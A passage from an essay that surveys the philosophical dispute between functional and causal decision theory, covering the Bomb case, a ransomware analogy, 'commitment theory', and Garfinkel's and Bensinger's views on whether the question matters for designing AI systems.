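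Bensinger asked Garfinkel what could make a principle like Don't Make Things Worse correct. He suggested that it might describe something people value for its own sake, or that it might help them get other things they value. He thought the second was false because UDT is more useful, and he was very sceptical that people care enough about feeling causally effective for the first to support CDT. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who relies on intuition. But whether UDT is more useful depends on which people we compare, so Bensinger also needs a reason to prefer his comparison.

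### The exchange of 2026

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 post on Bentham's Bulldog, argues that decision theories tell people which decisions are wise and sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. It concludes that anyone interested only in programming should not claim to have a better decision theory than philosophers do. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory", but would then have had no reason to write the rest of the post.

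The commenter is right that the definition alone doesn't refute FDT. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's R_UDT also has a view about which decisions are wise, namely the ones the best procedure selects. But the post has other arguments, including the Bomb case, and its request that defenders of FDT argue against separating rational dispositions from beneficial ones is fair.

The post also appeals to expert judgement, claiming that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. An earlier version made an exception for Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, until the post's author learned that he doesn't accept it either. A commenter objected that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry and that a significant number of them accept some form of FDT. Either way, the experts' judgement is relevant only if they have considered the question that FDT is meant to answer.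 If FDT is a theory of which dispositions or algorithms are best, their rejection of it as a theory of wise decisions is little evidence against it.

Not every defender of FDT changed the question. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) insists that FDT gives the right answers. It argues that people who object to limiting the comparison to fair problems would never apply the same scrutiny to any other way of making decisions.

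*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) is more conciliatory. Its author, a published decision theorist who asked to be counted among FDT's supporters, proposes a version that starts with whatever CDT recommends. The agent then looks for processes that, on good evidence, compute the same function as her decision. She departs from CDT only if she expects higher utility from treating their outputs as fixed together with hers, allowing for the chance that she is wrong about the match. This is meant to avoid MacAskill's puzzle about the foreign calculator, since the agent only needs a practical way to translate one calculator's outputs into the other's.

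The post also compares Bomb to ransomware. Criminals can encrypt a company's data and demand \$100 to restore it. An attack costs them money if the company refuses to pay, so they attack only companies they expect to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion cases the criminals attack it by mistake and it loses its data. The author considers refusing a winning policy despite this loss. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy," the post concludes, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

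The comparison makes refusing seem less strange, but it doesn't give critics a reason to start judging the policy. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits whoever made it, as the post acknowledges. People may also react differently to the two cases because refusing to pay a ransom hurts the criminals and may discourage others, whereas in Bomb there is nobody left to discourage.

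### Commitment theory

In July 2026, the writer who devised Bomb\* suggested granting the critics' point about acts and renaming FDT's subject *commitment theory*. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, while commitment theory would be about how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

The argument starts with blackmail by a nearly perfect predictor. Everyone agrees that a potential victim should commit in advance to refusing, if she can. She can't foresee every such situation, but she can commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The writer calls this the "great commitment" and thinks making it is good by definition.

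Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver who rescued her from the desert, leaves the \$1,000 when both boxes are full and takes the box with the bomb. The writer says she can act as FDT recommends without believing that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational. To make this behaviour easier to understand, the post describes a person in Bomb\* who reaches for the safe box but can't bring himself to take it, because that would betray his past self.

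Causal decision theorists can accept much of this. But the commitment isn't good by definition, because it may come too late to affect a prediction, just as adopting son-of-CDT may. Commitment theory also doesn't cover cases where the agent faces someone similar but not identical to her. In those cases, she still needs a view about what depends on her choice. The writer treats that question as a separate dispute between CDT and EDT.

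The commitment also has to be psychologically possible. The writer points out that people can tell themselves to get up early and then do it even though they don't feel like it. If the commitment leaves the person in Bomb\* unable to take the safe box, he has no choice left to evaluate. If he can still take it, we can ask whether he should, and a critic will say yes. Renaming the theory doesn't answer that question, but it lets people study commitments without first agreeing on the answer.

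The writer doesn't prefer this framing and thinks it ultimately fails. Explaining why taking the bomb is the correct decision requires considering whether one can change the past, whether there are alternate realities, and what computations are. The writer thinks the views common on LessWrong about these questions are much closer to the truth.

### What depends on the answer?

Garfinkel doubts that the dispute about rational acts makes much difference to the design of AI systems. He favours CDT but doesn't think anyone should build a system that always does what CDT recommends, and he said the few other CDT supporters he had asked or knew of agreed. R_CDT and R_UDT both support building systems that leave the \$1,000 behind when both boxes are full, because a designer normally acts before anyone has examined her machine and so can causally affect how others will treat it.

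He added that the criteria might diverge where cooperation doesn't depend on causal influence, though he had no settled view about such cases. Suppose two designers who reason alike work separately, each building a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma above against the other's machine. Neither designer can affect what the other builds. CDT and FDT disagree about what they should build, just as they disagree about acts. By CDT's standard, each should build a machine that defects, since it will earn 1 more whatever the other machine does. By FDT's standard, each should build one that cooperates, because the other designer will probably reach the same decision, and both machines will then get 2 instead of 1.

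Even so, in *Realism and Rationality* Garfinkel gave research on normative decision theory less than a 10% chance of helping to prevent large-scale accidents with AI. Supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how a given machine will behave and what will result from building it. He didn't see how settling what an agent *should* do would help engineers tell which designs lead to disaster. He was somewhat more optimistic, though not very hopeful, about studying how algorithms perform.

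Bensinger answered that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute study decision theory because the odd recommendations of CDT and EDT suggest to them that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work. He said they weren't trying to choose a decision theory to install in a machine. Garfinkel doubted that normative claims would help correct that misunderstanding. He said that learning that utilitarianism is true would not teach us much about the computer science of decision-making.

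The answer might also affect how people live. Christiano's rough rule for weighing a choice is to consider what would follow if other people had expected it. Under that rule, someone deciding whether to reveal a secret should take into account that nobody would have told her if they had expected her to reveal it. A causal decision theorist can usually agree, because a reputation for discretion is useful, but may disagree if revealing the secret would do some good and nobody could ever find out who revealed it.

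Bensinger illustrates a practical difference with exact copies. If scientists learned to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, they could easily have a CDT supporter play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. Like the machine that Soares and Fallenstein describe, she would cooperate only if she had changed her procedure before the copying. Otherwise she and her copy would almost certainly both defect, whereas two copies of an FDT follower would both cooperate.

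Bensinger worried that praising CDT makes it harder for people to change themselves in time, even though CDT recommends the change. He added that if CDT were the most rational theory, it would be better to admit this than to hide it.
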